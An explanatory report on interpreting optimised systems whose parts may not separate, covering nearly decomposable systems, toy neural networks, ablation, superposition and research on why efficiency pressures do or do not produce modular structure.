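# Interpreting highly optimised systems whose components cannot be separated

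## Modules, black boxes and what it means to explain a system

Interpretability is the study of how a complicated system produces its behaviour, as distinct from how well it performs. The term comes mostly from research on neural networks, the programs behind current artificial intelligence, but the problem arises wherever an optimisation procedure determined a system's internal workings. Such a procedure starts from a poor or random candidate, adjusts it, scores the result and repeats, sometimes billions of times. This is how neural networks are trained, and how artificial evolution produced an electronic circuit that tells two audio tones apart. The people who run these procedures choose the score and the search method, but not the mechanism that results. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a neural network can work without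 its developers understanding that mechanism.

Someone may later have to understand the system, such as an engineer who must predict what it will do in unfamiliar conditions or an auditor who must check what it relies on. Sharkey and colleagues set a practical standard for understanding, which an explanation that merely sounds right does not meet. A person understands a network's decisions if knowing the mechanism lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal such as controlling it.

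### Explaining by dividing

The usual way to explain a machine is functional decomposition, which means dividing it into parts, identifying what each part does, and showing how the parts together produce its behaviour. In a central heating system, the thermostat measures the temperature, the boiler heats water, and the pump moves the water to the radiators. If the boiler is hot and the radiators are cold, the pump is probably at fault, and a plumber can replace it without touching the boiler.

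We can explain human designs one part at a time because their makers built them that way. They divided the problem on paper before building the machine, gave the pieces to different people, agreed on what would pass between the pieces, and tested each piece alone. Such a part is called a module. It performs one function, and changing or removing it has little effect on the other functions.

Philosophers of science have a broader name for the result, mechanistic explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an account of entities and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon, and counts it a virtue of such accounts that they show where to intervene. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mechanisms in Science*, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's 1993 book *Discovering Complexity* built a model of scientific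 discovery on two methods of reverse engineering, decomposition and localisation (assigning a function to a particular part). Sharkey and colleagues add that after dividing the system and describing the pieces, the analyst has to test the descriptions. A failed test may mean that the analyst gave the pieces the wrong roles or divided the system in the wrong way.

Not everyone accepts that explaining a system requires dividing it into parts. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero (2013) argue that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both decomposition and localisation. They conclude that either the idea of mechanistic explanation must be broadened to cover these cases or biology has explanations of another kind. If they are right, a system without separable parts cannot be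 explained by decomposition, but other kinds of explanation remain possible.

### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

The parts of a system can be more or less separate. The economist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its subsystems are weak compared with the interactions inside them, but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles.

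A smaller version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Each entry in the table is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference. The values are similar in size to those in Simon's table, where neighbours in the same room have a value of 100 and neighbours in different rooms have a value of 1 or 2.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 100 | 0 | 0 |
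| **A2** | 100 | – | 2 | 0 |
| **B1** | 0 | 2 | – | 100 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |

Suppose A's cubicles start at 26 and 14 degrees and B's at 12 and 8. Room A soon settles near 20 and room B near 10, and over a much longer period both drift to 15. The gap between the two cubicles in a room closes at a relative rate of about 200, since one cools while the other warms. The gap between the rooms closes at a rate of about 2, because only one weak link joins them and the heat each room gains or loses is spread over two cubicles. So if the gap within a room halves in five minutes, the gap between the rooms takes about eight hours to halve.

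This makes the building easy to explain. In the short run one can study room A and ignore room B, and in the long run one thermometer per room is enough. If every empty or weak cell of the table held 100 instead, every temperature difference would close at the same rate, and no grouping of the cubicles into rooms would be better than any other.

Another of Simon's examples shows how much work independence saves. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and a burglar searching blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can find the settings one dial at a time and needs only about 500 attempts.

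Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems make up a tiny fraction of conceivable systems but are common in nature, because complex things form faster when they can form from smaller, stable ones. He also wrote that complex systems without this structure may "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". If so, the world looks orderly partly because people overlook these systems. His argument about nature concerns systems that grow by assembling stable pieces, and a procedure that adjusts every piece at once does not obviously meet that condition.

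### A neural network small enough to check by hand

A neural network does a large amount of simple arithmetic. Each unit, or neuron, takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result. Many neurons apply a simple rule to the sum before passing it on. One common rule, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before.

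Imagine a network that runs a greenhouse in a place without frost. Its inputs are the day's high temperature H and low temperature L. One output controls a fan and should equal the high. The other controls a heater and should equal the low. Between inputs and outputs lies a layer of two neurons:

- neuron 1 = ReLU(1 × H + 1 × L)
- neuron 2 = ReLU(1 × H − 1 × L)
- fan = 0.5 × neuron 1 + 0.5 × neuron 2
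- heater = 0.5 × neuron 1 − 0.5 × neuron 2

On a day with a high of 20 and a low of 10, neuron 1 computes 30 and neuron 2 computes 10. The fan output is 15 + 5 = 20 and the heater output is 15 − 5 = 10, both correct. The eight multipliers are the weights, which stay the same every day. The values 30 and 10 are activations, which change with the input.

Real networks differ from this one mainly in size and in how they connect their layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for one of the two main building blocks of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The formula is W₂ · σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the block's input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are added constants and σ is a rule such as ReLU. The greenhouse network has this form, with both constants at zero.

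Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent. Suppose that early in training the weight from neuron 2 to the fan is 0.3, and all the others are already right. The fan output for the same day is then 15 + 3 = 18, two degrees too low, and the squared error is 4. The gradient is the rate at which that error changes as the weight changes. Here it is 2 × (18 − 20) × 10 = −40, and the minus sign means that raising the weight lowers the error. Gradient descent therefore raises the weight by a small amount, for instance 0.002 × 40 = 0.08, to 0.38. The output rises to 18.8 and the squared error falls to 1.44. In practice the procedure adjusts all the weights together, over very many examples, and nothing in it favours neurons that have only one function.

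### Black boxes and white boxes

How much an analyst can learn about such a system depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability only to choose inputs and study the outputs. White-box access covers the whole system, including its weights and activations, and lets the analyst train it further. Grey-box access lies in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three levels and reports that AI companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access.

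Casper and colleagues object that black-box access prevents anyone from studying components separately. The greenhouse example shows why that matters. Suppose a second network has one neuron that copies the high and another that copies the low, and each neuron feeds one output. Only this second network has an obvious module for each output, but in a frost-free climate the two networks give identical outputs on every possible day, so nobody could tell them apart from a record of their ordinary behaviour, however long.

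An unusual input can distinguish the two networks. Given an impossible day with a high of 10 and a low of 20, the first network outputs 15 for both, because ReLU sets neuron 2 to zero, while the second outputs 10 and 20. Williams and colleagues argue more generally that a system's behaviour in edge cases, and the way it breaks down, can be characteristic of a particular mechanism. Black-box study can therefore narrow down the candidate mechanisms if someone thinks of the right input to test.

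### Ablation, subspaces, features and circuits

Ablation means removing part of a system, or fixing it at a constant value, to see what stops working. On the day with a high of 20 and a low of 10, setting either neuron to zero breaks both the fan and heater functions. The fan output drops to 5 and the heater output to −5 when neuron 1 is set to zero, and both outputs become 15 when neuron 2 is.

The result of an ablation also depends on which inputs are tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats ablation as a test of whether an internal variable matters to a behaviour on a specified distribution of inputs. When a day's high and low are equal, neuron 2 is already at zero, so ablating it changes nothing. An analyst who tested only such days would conclude that neuron 2 is useless.

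The two activations can also serve as coordinates of a point on a plane, with one axis per neuron. The point (30, 10) is 20 steps along the direction (1, 1) plus 10 steps along the direction (1, −1). Removing the component along (1, 1) changes the activations to (10, −10), so the fan output falls to 0 and the heater output stays at 10. Removing the component along (1, −1) instead keeps the fan output at 20 and reduces the heater output to 0. Each function can therefore fail without the other, which neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. One or more directions like these define a subspace. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) sets out the view that subspaces are the basic units of a network's representations, and that a single neuron is the special case in which the subspace lies along one axis.

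A feature is a property that the network represents, such as the day's high, which it represents with the direction (1, 1). Barez and colleagues instead use the word for the internal structure that represents the property, and require that its activation both predict the property's presence and influence related behaviour. Williams and colleagues warn that researchers switch between the two senses, so it helps to check which one an author means. Large networks may represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions (superposition).

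In this field, a circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is thought to carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by holding the rest of the network at constant values and running only the circuit, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes. A circuit need not be a module. In the greenhouse network, for example, the fan's circuit and the heater's circuit each contain both neurons.

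### Three claims that people confuse

When an expert reports that a system "has no parts", the report may mean any of the following:

- The individual units have no single role.
- No division into parts exists.
- Nobody has found a division yet.

The greenhouse network shows that a network can divide cleanly even when its units lack single roles. Ablating either neuron harms both outputs, yet the two diagonal directions separate the outputs perfectly. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that researchers have repeatedly mistaken unspecialised neurons for a lack of modular structure. They re-examined a type of network that earlier work had judged non-modular on these grounds. After rotating the activations or applying a more general linear remixing, they found subspaces whose removal damaged mainly one task.

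It is far harder to show that no division exists, because a failed search is evidence only against the kinds of division it covered. Saha and colleagues tried regrouping the neurons, then rotations, then linear maps with a limit on distortion. A network that could not be divided by any of these methods might still divide in some nonlinear way. The conclusion also depends on how much interaction between parts the analyst accepts. Simon noted that the stricter one is about weak links, the fewer systems count as nearly decomposable, so a claim that a system has "no parts" should state how much interaction was allowed.

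Usually, nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to divide the system into parts. Sharkey and colleagues report that neurons, attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) and whole layers are all poor units to divide a network into, and that the right way to divide one remains a central open problem. This gap in current research does not show that networks are indivisible.

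Williams and colleagues question whether there must be one right division. Even the greenhouse network has two useful ones. Neuron 2 computes the day's temperature range, so it is a useful part for someone asking what the network measures, while the diagonal directions are more useful to someone who wants to switch off the fan and leave the heater running. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

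The rest of this report depends on distinguishing the three claims, because they call for different work. If the units lack single roles, the analyst should look for a different kind of part. If nobody has found a way to divide the system, the search can continue. Only good evidence that no usable division exists justifies giving up the search for parts and analysing the system as a whole.

| Task | Question it answers |
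|---|---|
| Examine what the optimisation rewarded | Is there reason to expect separate parts? |
| Study how units share work | How can the same neurons serve many functions? |
| Ask the system how it works | Does its self-report match its mechanism? |
| Test and train self-reports | Do the reports depend on the internal states they describe? |
| Test for separate parts | Can each function fail while the other keeps working? |
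| Search the activations | Which directions carry which features? |
| Search the weights | Which learned numbers carry out which computation? |
| Analyse the system without parts | What can one still predict or guarantee about its behaviour? |
| Check the explanation | Does it describe the process that produced the behaviour? |

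## Why optimising for efficiency tends to remove separate parts

An analyst who knows how a system was optimised can often predict whether it has modules without looking inside. The prediction depends mostly on which resources the score penalised and whether the task changed during optimisation.

A system optimised for a fixed task and judged only on its results probably has no modules. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) report that simulated evolution almost always produces systems that nobody can decompose, whether in software, neural networks or hardware (such as the tone-detecting circuit). They explain that non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually score higher. Even a simulation that starts from a modular design soon loses it, because there are so many possible new connections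 between modules that mutation almost always produces one that raises the score.

The two reasons affect a search differently. If non-modular solutions are only more numerous, a search will usually find one, but a slight preference for modules could change that. If they also score higher, a search that starts from a modular solution will move away from it. Kashtan and colleagues built a model small enough to work out both effects by hand.

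### Two inputs and two outputs

The system in the model turns two numbers into two numbers, using four weights:

- output 1 = a × input 1 + b × input 2
- output 2 = c × input 1 + d × input 2

It is modular when b and c are zero, so that each output depends only on its own input. Its fitness has two terms, both negative:

fitness = −ε(a² + b² + c² + d²) − (squared error of the outputs)

The first term is the burden of building and maintaining the connections. Kashtan and colleagues chose squares because the burden of making proteins in the bacterium *E. coli* rises roughly quadratically. The number ε is small because getting the right answer matters more than reducing this burden.

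Suppose the goal is to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1). Then a + b must equal 1, and so must c + d. The identity matrix, with a = d = 1 and b = c = 0, does this and is modular. Its squares add up to 2, so it costs 2ε. A matrix with ½ in all four places also gives the right answer. Its squares add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, so it costs ε. The entangled system costs half as much, because two connections of half strength are cheaper than one of full strength when the cost is a square. (The exact optimum is 1/(2 + ε) in each place, a shade under a half.)

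When the weights start at the identity matrix and follow the gradient of the fitness function, they can move from (1, 0) to (½, ½) without causing an error, because every pair with a + b = 1 gives the right answer. They move slowly along this line. Kashtan and colleagues calculate that errors in the output shrink at a rate of 2(2 + ε), while the distance to (½, ½) shrinks at a rate of 2ε. With ε at 0.01, the rates are 4.02 and 0.02, a ratio of about 200. The modules therefore disappear long after the system has learned its task, and its performance on that task does not reveal the change.

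The input (1, −1) distinguishes the two matrices, because the identity matrix outputs (1, −1) and the matrix of halves outputs (0, 0).

### What happens when the goal changes

That input can also define a second goal. Suppose the task alternates between turning (1, 1) into (1, 1) and turning (1, −1) into (1, −1). The second goal requires a − b = 1. Combined with a + b = 1, this gives a = 1 and b = 0, and the same reasoning gives c = 0 and d = 1. Only the identity matrix meets both goals, and it has the highest average fitness if the goals switch quickly.

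Kashtan and colleagues call this regime modularly varying goals, because the goals change but all divide into the same subproblems. Changing the goals in this way also removes the slow slide. If the system spends half its time on each goal, every rate becomes 2(1 + ε), which is about a hundred times the slow rate above when ε is 0.01. For either goal alone, the modular solution is still half as efficient as the best one. Once the goals stop changing, the system loses its modules as the weights drift back towards the halves.

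Variation alone is not enough. With three or more inputs, two randomly chosen goals generally share no solution, and a system that alternates between them ends up bad at both. Kashtan and colleagues call this evolutionary confusion.

The model's linearity limits how far the result generalises. A linear system could learn both goals at the same time, and presenting them together would also single out the identity matrix. The second goal adds information about inputs that the first never covered. This suggests checking whether the inputs to any trained system varied independently during training. If two quantities always rose and fell together, the system could have used one in place of the other.

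Independent inputs do not guarantee separate parts in a system with a middle layer. On frost-free days, the greenhouse network's overall map is the identity matrix, yet both of its neurons serve both outputs. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) describe the general case in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*. When two consecutive layers must together produce the identity, the first can be any invertible matrix as long as the second is its inverse, and nearly all such pairs are entangled.

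### The cost rule decides which design is cheap

The matrix of halves had a lower penalty than the identity matrix because the penalty was a sum of squares, and other formulas give different results. Each number in the table is the total penalty for the four weights, before multiplying by ε.

| Cost of a weight w | Matrix of halves | Identity matrix | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 2 | halves |
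| w² ÷ (1 + w²) | 0.8 | 1 | halves |
| absolute value of w | 2 | 2 | tie |
| absolute value of w ÷ (1 + absolute value of w) | 1.33 | 1 | identity |
| 1 for any weight other than zero | 4 | 2 | identity |

Kashtan and colleagues remark that absolute values and saturating costs (which level off as a weight grows) lead to conclusions similar to those from squares. This does not hold for the choice between these two matrices in the two-by-two case, where absolute values give a tie and the two saturating costs in the table give different results. But Kashtan and colleagues call the two-by-two case degenerate, and their remark is more accurate for their example with three inputs.

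In that task, output 1 should copy input 1, while outputs 2 and 3 should be the sum and the difference of inputs 2 and 3. The fixed goal is to produce the correct outputs for only two examples, the inputs (1, −1, −1.4) and (0.5, 1.2, −1.9). Under the cost of squares, the best system is again entangled, with a cost of 3.7ε against 5ε for the modular one. The best system is also entangled under the cost of absolute values. It computes output 1 entirely from inputs 2 and 3, using the formula −0.335 × input 2 − 0.475 × input 3, which gives the correct result in both examples at a cost of 0.81. Copying input 1 would have a cost of 1.

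Minimising the number of connections works better, though not as well as the smaller case suggests. It correctly gives a single connection from input 1 to output 1. For each of the other two outputs, three pairs of connections fit the examples, but only one pair uses the right inputs. Nine systems therefore tie for the fewest connections, and only one of them is modular. Penalising each connection makes a system sparse, but not necessarily modular.

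### Ten gates or eleven

Kashtan and colleagues start from an earlier study by Kashtan and Alon, which found the same contrast between fixed and varying goals in simulated logic circuits. The circuits consist of NAND gates, which output "false" only when both inputs are true. The fixed goal was (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. Circuits that evolved towards this goal were typically compact and entangled, and the example in the paper has 10 gates.

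In other runs the goal switched every 20 generations between that formula and the same formula with OR in place of AND. The circuits that evolved were typically modular and slightly larger. One example has 11 gates in three modules, one for each XOR and a third that combines their outputs. When the goal switched, a few mutations rewired the connections and left the XOR modules unchanged.

A textbook design for the fixed goal also uses 10 gates, four NAND gates for each XOR and two for the AND, and its modules are entirely separate. Modularity therefore does not require an extra gate, and saving gates does not explain why evolution entangled the circuit. A better explanation is that few of the many circuits that compute the formula are modular, and a search with a fixed goal does not favour those few.

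Varying the goal also sped up evolution. In the logic circuits, the speed-up was greater for harder problems, growing roughly as the 0.7th power of the time evolution needed under a fixed goal.

### Scoring modularity

Comparing larger networks by eye is unreliable, and most of this research uses a score called Q. To compute it, one divides the nodes of a network into groups, takes the fraction of connections that lie inside a group, and subtracts the fraction one would expect if the same nodes had been wired at random. Q is the highest value that any division gives. As a formula,

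Q = sum over groups of [ l/L − (k/2L)² ]

where L is the number of connections in the network, l is the number inside the group, and k is the number of connection ends that belong to the group's nodes.

Two triangles joined by one link form a network with 7 links, and 6 of them, a fraction of 0.86, fall inside a triangle. Each triangle has 7 of the 14 link ends, so the expected fraction is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5, and Q is 0.86 − 0.5 = 0.36. If all six nodes link to one another instead, only 6 of the 15 links fall inside the two triples. Q is then 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which is lower than the zero from leaving all the nodes in a single group.

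Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, investigated whether varying goals had produced modules in nature. They ranked 117 species of bacteria by how changeable their habitats are, from species that live only inside a host to species that live in soil, and measured the modularity of each one's metabolic network, in which the nodes are chemicals and the links are reactions. Because even random networks have some clusters by chance, they used a normalised modularity score, Qm, which is 0 for the average random network of the same kind and 1 for the highest score possible. Species from more changeable habitats tended to have more modular networks, with a correlation of 0.63, but this fell to 0.24 when network size was held constant.

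This finding did not hold up when Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis on 115 of the species. The correlation reappeared, at 0.31, with an early version of the reaction database, but it was −0.03 with the latest version, which contained many more known reactions. The original pattern was probably a product of missing data, so the case for varying goals rests much more on simulations and mathematics than on evidence from bacteria.

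Parter and colleagues describe one comparison between bacteria that shows how separate pathways can merge. *E. coli*, which moves between its host and the outside world, has two separate pathways that make the same intermediate chemical, one on the way to histidine and one on the way to purines. Its relative *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and supplies them with amino acids, so its need to make histidine never changes. In *Buchnera*, the purine pathway relies on the histidine pathway for the chemical, and many of the genes serve both purposes, so the organism does the same work with fewer enzymes.

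### Charging for connections

A brain's wiring uses material and energy and delays signals, and neuroscientists have long suspected that these burdens made brains modular. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested this idea with networks that evolve towards a fixed goal.

Each network received eight inputs, like the pixels of a small retina. Certain patterns on the left four pixels counted as an object, as did a slightly different set of patterns on the right four. For each of the 256 possible images, the network had to answer whether there was an object on both sides. The task therefore had two natural subproblems, but the performance score didn't require a network to solve them separately.

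Clune and colleagues compared two ways of selecting networks. The first used only the percentage of correct answers. The second also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, and applied that criterion a quarter of the time. They ran each kind 50 times, with 1,000 networks per population and 25,000 generations per run, and examined the best network from every run.

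| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that separated left inputs from right inputs | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one node that solved the left side and another that solved the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt when "both sides" became "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt to the reverse change | 222.5 | 12 |

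(For the adaptation times, they used networks that had already reached a perfect score.)

This penalty also uses squares, but it has the opposite result from the one in the two-by-two model because it squares a different quantity. Kashtan and colleagues penalise the strength of a connection, so a weak connection adds almost nothing to the penalty. Clune and colleagues penalise its length, so a weak connection adds as much as a strong one of the same length, and replacing one connection with two of half the strength does not reduce the penalty. They found similar results when they penalised the number of connections and ignored length. Modularity also stayed high, with a Q of 0.35, when they shuffled the positions of the inputs so that the pixels were no longer grouped into left and right.

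Control experiments ruled out some less interesting explanations. Selecting for a higher random number instead of a lower connection cost did not have the same effect, and neither did making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one.

Clune and colleagues suggest that networks under the extra constraint performed better because they had fewer connections to tune and because mutations did less damage to other parts of the network. They also searched for good networks at every combination of connection cost and modularity, and found perfect scores across a wide range of combinations. On this task, entangled and modular networks could perform equally well, so selection for performance alone favoured neither. Only the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were reliably modular.

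In the same experiments, the best network did not separate left from right in 44 per cent of the runs with a connection cost, so an analyst can only treat separation as probable, even under conditions that favour it. The connection cost also raised Q when Clune and colleagues set a task that cannot be divided because it needs information from all eight pixels, so it produces clusters of nodes whether or not there are separate functions for them to perform.

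In more recent studies, too, the effect depends on the details. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) studied artificial networks in which training could adjust the neurons' positions. It reports that modularity rose steadily with the strength of the penalty in networks penalised for distance, but seemed to peak at a weaker penalty in the others. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026), evolutionary optimisation steeply reduced the connection cost of networks that predict chaotic systems. Their modularity stayed within a narrow band throughout, so reducing connection cost need not make a network more modular.

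### Noise can do it too

Training does not penalise wiring in most artificial neural networks, but many use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and amounts to a penalty on the sum of squared weights.

The greenhouse network shows what this penalty does when there is a layer in the middle. Its first-layer weights all have size 1 and its second-layer weights have size 0.5. Dividing the first set by 1.41 and multiplying the second by 1.41 leaves the outputs unchanged and gives all eight weights a size of 0.71. Their squares now add up to 4. A network with one neuron for the high and one for the low needs four weights of size 1, so it has the same sum of squares and weight decay penalises both networks equally.

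Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, looked for a training pressure that favours separate parts. Their networks had four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons, with every neuron connected to all those in the next layer. Each output had to equal its own randomly chosen nonlinear function of one input. During training they added random noise to the activations, whose variance was proportional to |h|^α, where h is the activation. At α = 0 the variance is the same for every neuron, and at α = 1 or 2 it is larger for more active neurons.

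With no noise, or with uniform noise (α = 0), the networks solved the task with thoroughly mixed connections. With α at 1 or 2, the connections separated into four clusters, one per input. The failure of uniform noise to separate the connections is unsurprising, because Qian and colleagues show that in a network with one hidden layer it has the same effect as penalising squared weights.

They attribute the success of mixed networks to cancellation. In a mixed network, an output receives traces of inputs that should not affect it, and the weights make these traces cancel. For example, the greenhouse fan adds half of H + L to half of H − L, which cancels the low temperature, L. If each neuron has its own error, the traces no longer cancel exactly.

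This cannot be the whole explanation, as the greenhouse example shows. Suppose the high is 20, the low is 10, and each neuron has noise with a variance of σ²h². In the network with equal weights, the expected squared error, summed over both outputs, is 450σ² + 50σ² = 500σ². The network with separate neurons has the same total, 400σ² + 100σ². On frost-free days the greenhouse network is linear, because no neuron's sum is negative and ReLU changes only negative sums. Qian and colleagues likewise found no modules in a linear network with this noise. The neurons have to respond nonlinearly for modules to form, and the kind of nonlinearity matters. A variant of ReLU worked well, while functions that flatten out for large inputs gave much weaker modules.

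Noise slows training, and strong noise harms performance. Qian and colleagues therefore derived a penalty that has the same effect without adding noise. It is the sum, over all connections, of the squared weight multiplied by a power of the sending neuron's activation. Training with this penalty also produced four clusters. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training, did too, because switching off a more active neuron causes a larger error. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights gave sparse connections without modules, as in the three-input example above.

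The method needs a lot of data. The network can learn that output 1 does not depend on input 2 only if its training examples lie close together in every direction. If one input needs m examples, D inputs need on the order of m^D. If m is 10, four inputs need on the order of ten thousand examples and eight need a hundred million. A pressure towards modules may therefore have no visible effect on a task with many independent factors.

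The methods these studies use to detect modules would miss separable subspaces like those of the greenhouse network, because Qian and colleagues cluster neurons by the inputs they receive and Q groups individual nodes. Where weight decay leaves a network mixed, the evidence therefore shows only that its neurons share work.

### Efficient in what?

Knowing that a system is efficient doesn't let us predict anything about its parts unless we also know which resource is scarce. If optimisation penalises strong connections, it favours spreading a function over many weak ones. If it penalises every connection equally, whatever its strength, it favours having few connections, which often produces modules when the task can be divided. If the number of neurons or enzymes is limited, the obvious way to use fewer is to share them between functions, as happens in *Buchnera* and in superposition in neural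 networks.

Whether optimisation produces separate parts also depends on how the procedure changes its candidates. Friedlander and colleagues kept the goal fixed, did not penalise connections and varied only the form of the mutations. In some simulations a mutation added a random number to a weight, and in others it multiplied the weight by a random number. Both kinds reached high fitness, but when the goal was modular, only multiplication led to modular systems.

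Friedlander and colleagues' smallest example has two weights that must add up to 1. The population spreads out along the whole line of solutions when mutations add to the weights, but gathers near (1, 0) and (0, 1) when mutations multiply them. A weight of 0.01 multiplied by 1.5 becomes only 0.015, so a weight that has come close to zero tends to stay there. If selection is too strict, the population cannot move far enough along the line to get near zero. Friedlander and colleagues argue that real mutations are closer to multiplication, because they alter the binding energy between molecules, and the strength of an interaction depends exponentially on that energy. Gradient descent follows neither rule, so the result does not transfer directly to neural networks, but it does show that the score being optimised is not enough to predict whether a system will have separate parts.

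For an ordinary neural network, trained on one fixed mixture of data with weight decay and no penalty on wiring, the evidence suggests that neurons share functions, so assigning a function to each neuron is a poor way to begin the analysis. Dropout, a penalty on activity, physical wiring and a history of changing tasks each make it more reasonable to look first for modules among the neurons themselves.

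### Does perfect efficiency look like noise?

A more sweeping argument concerns the limit of efficiency and applies whichever resource is being saved. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, argues that intelligent algorithms tend to become very complicated as they approach the best possible performance, partly because a maximally compressed object looks like noise. Wyeth calls the essay "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification", but the point about compression is a standard result of algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a description of something can be.

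Let p be the shortest program that prints some text, and suppose p contained a pattern, such as a repeated passage. Then one could write a shorter program q that reconstructs p and runs it. But q would print the same text, so p would not be the shortest. Therefore p can't contain any pattern that would shorten it by more than the small, fixed length of the instruction "reconstruct and run". Its bits could be mistaken for a record of coin tosses.

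Wyeth also cites Shane Legg's 2006 proof that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. No short program can therefore predict everything, and a system that predicts a complicated world well will contain a lot of information. One reader of the essay made a similar point without the theorem, arguing that facts such as the usual colour of tyres have to be stored somewhere, so a learning algorithm has to acquire any that are not in the source code.

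These results limit how short an explanation can be. If a system is already its own shortest description, no complete account of it can be much shorter. A page of equations could not replace a very capable network that was already this compressed.

A highly compressed system can still have separate parts. Suppose a program must print two long, unrelated texts. The shortest such program is roughly the shortest program for the first text followed by the shortest program for the second, with a brief note marking where the first ends. The whole program looks like noise, yet scrambling its second half destroys the second text and leaves the first intact, so the halves are separate modules. Compression merges functions that have something in common, because storing the common part twice wastes space, but merging functions that share nothing saves no space. Legg's theorem does not rule out separate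 parts either, since it bounds how much a predictor must contain, not how the contents are arranged.

Trained systems are also not at the limit, where a system is the shortest program that does its job. The retina networks of Clune and colleagues reached perfect scores with many different amounts of wiring, so most of them had more than the task required. Gradient descent reduces an error, perhaps with a penalty on squared weights, but it does not directly minimise program length. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a given text, so nobody can confirm that a large system has reached the limit. When a table of weights looks like noise, it is more likely that the reader does not yet know the code than that the weights cannot be compressed further.

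## How neural networks use the same units for many functions

A neuron may serve several functions for different reasons. The network may have stored its features along directions that do not line up with its neurons, as the greenhouse network does. It may have more features than neurons, so that features have to share neurons (superposition). Or training may have built each function out of scattered and duplicated pieces. The right method depends on the reason. Rotating the axes separates the greenhouse network's functions, but no rotation can separate features that outnumber the neurons or reassemble a scattered function.

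### More features than neurons

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of superposition to the report *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022). Superposition relies on features being sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Few passages of text mention a dog and few are in French, so a layer rarely has to represent both facts at once.

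In the simplest model, each feature has a direction, and the layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To read a feature, one takes the inner product of the activations with its direction (multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results). Directions at right angles have an inner product of zero, so their features do not affect each other's readings. But a layer of m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles. If it represents more than m features, some directions must overlap, and reading one of those features also picks up part of the features it overlaps with. This is called interference.

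Suppose a layer of two neurons has to hold three features, at 120 degrees to one another:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The inner product of any two is −0.5. The table gives the three readings when each feature is either absent (0) or present (1).

| Features present | Activations | Readings | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
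| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the interference is negative and ReLU removes it, so the result is exactly right. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and no method of reading could distinguish that input from an empty one.

How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each is present on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on only 0.7 per cent of inputs, and sharing neurons gives an average squared error of about 0.004. The error is 0.05 if two features get a neuron each and the third is always read as absent. If each feature is present half the time, sharing is slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.5.

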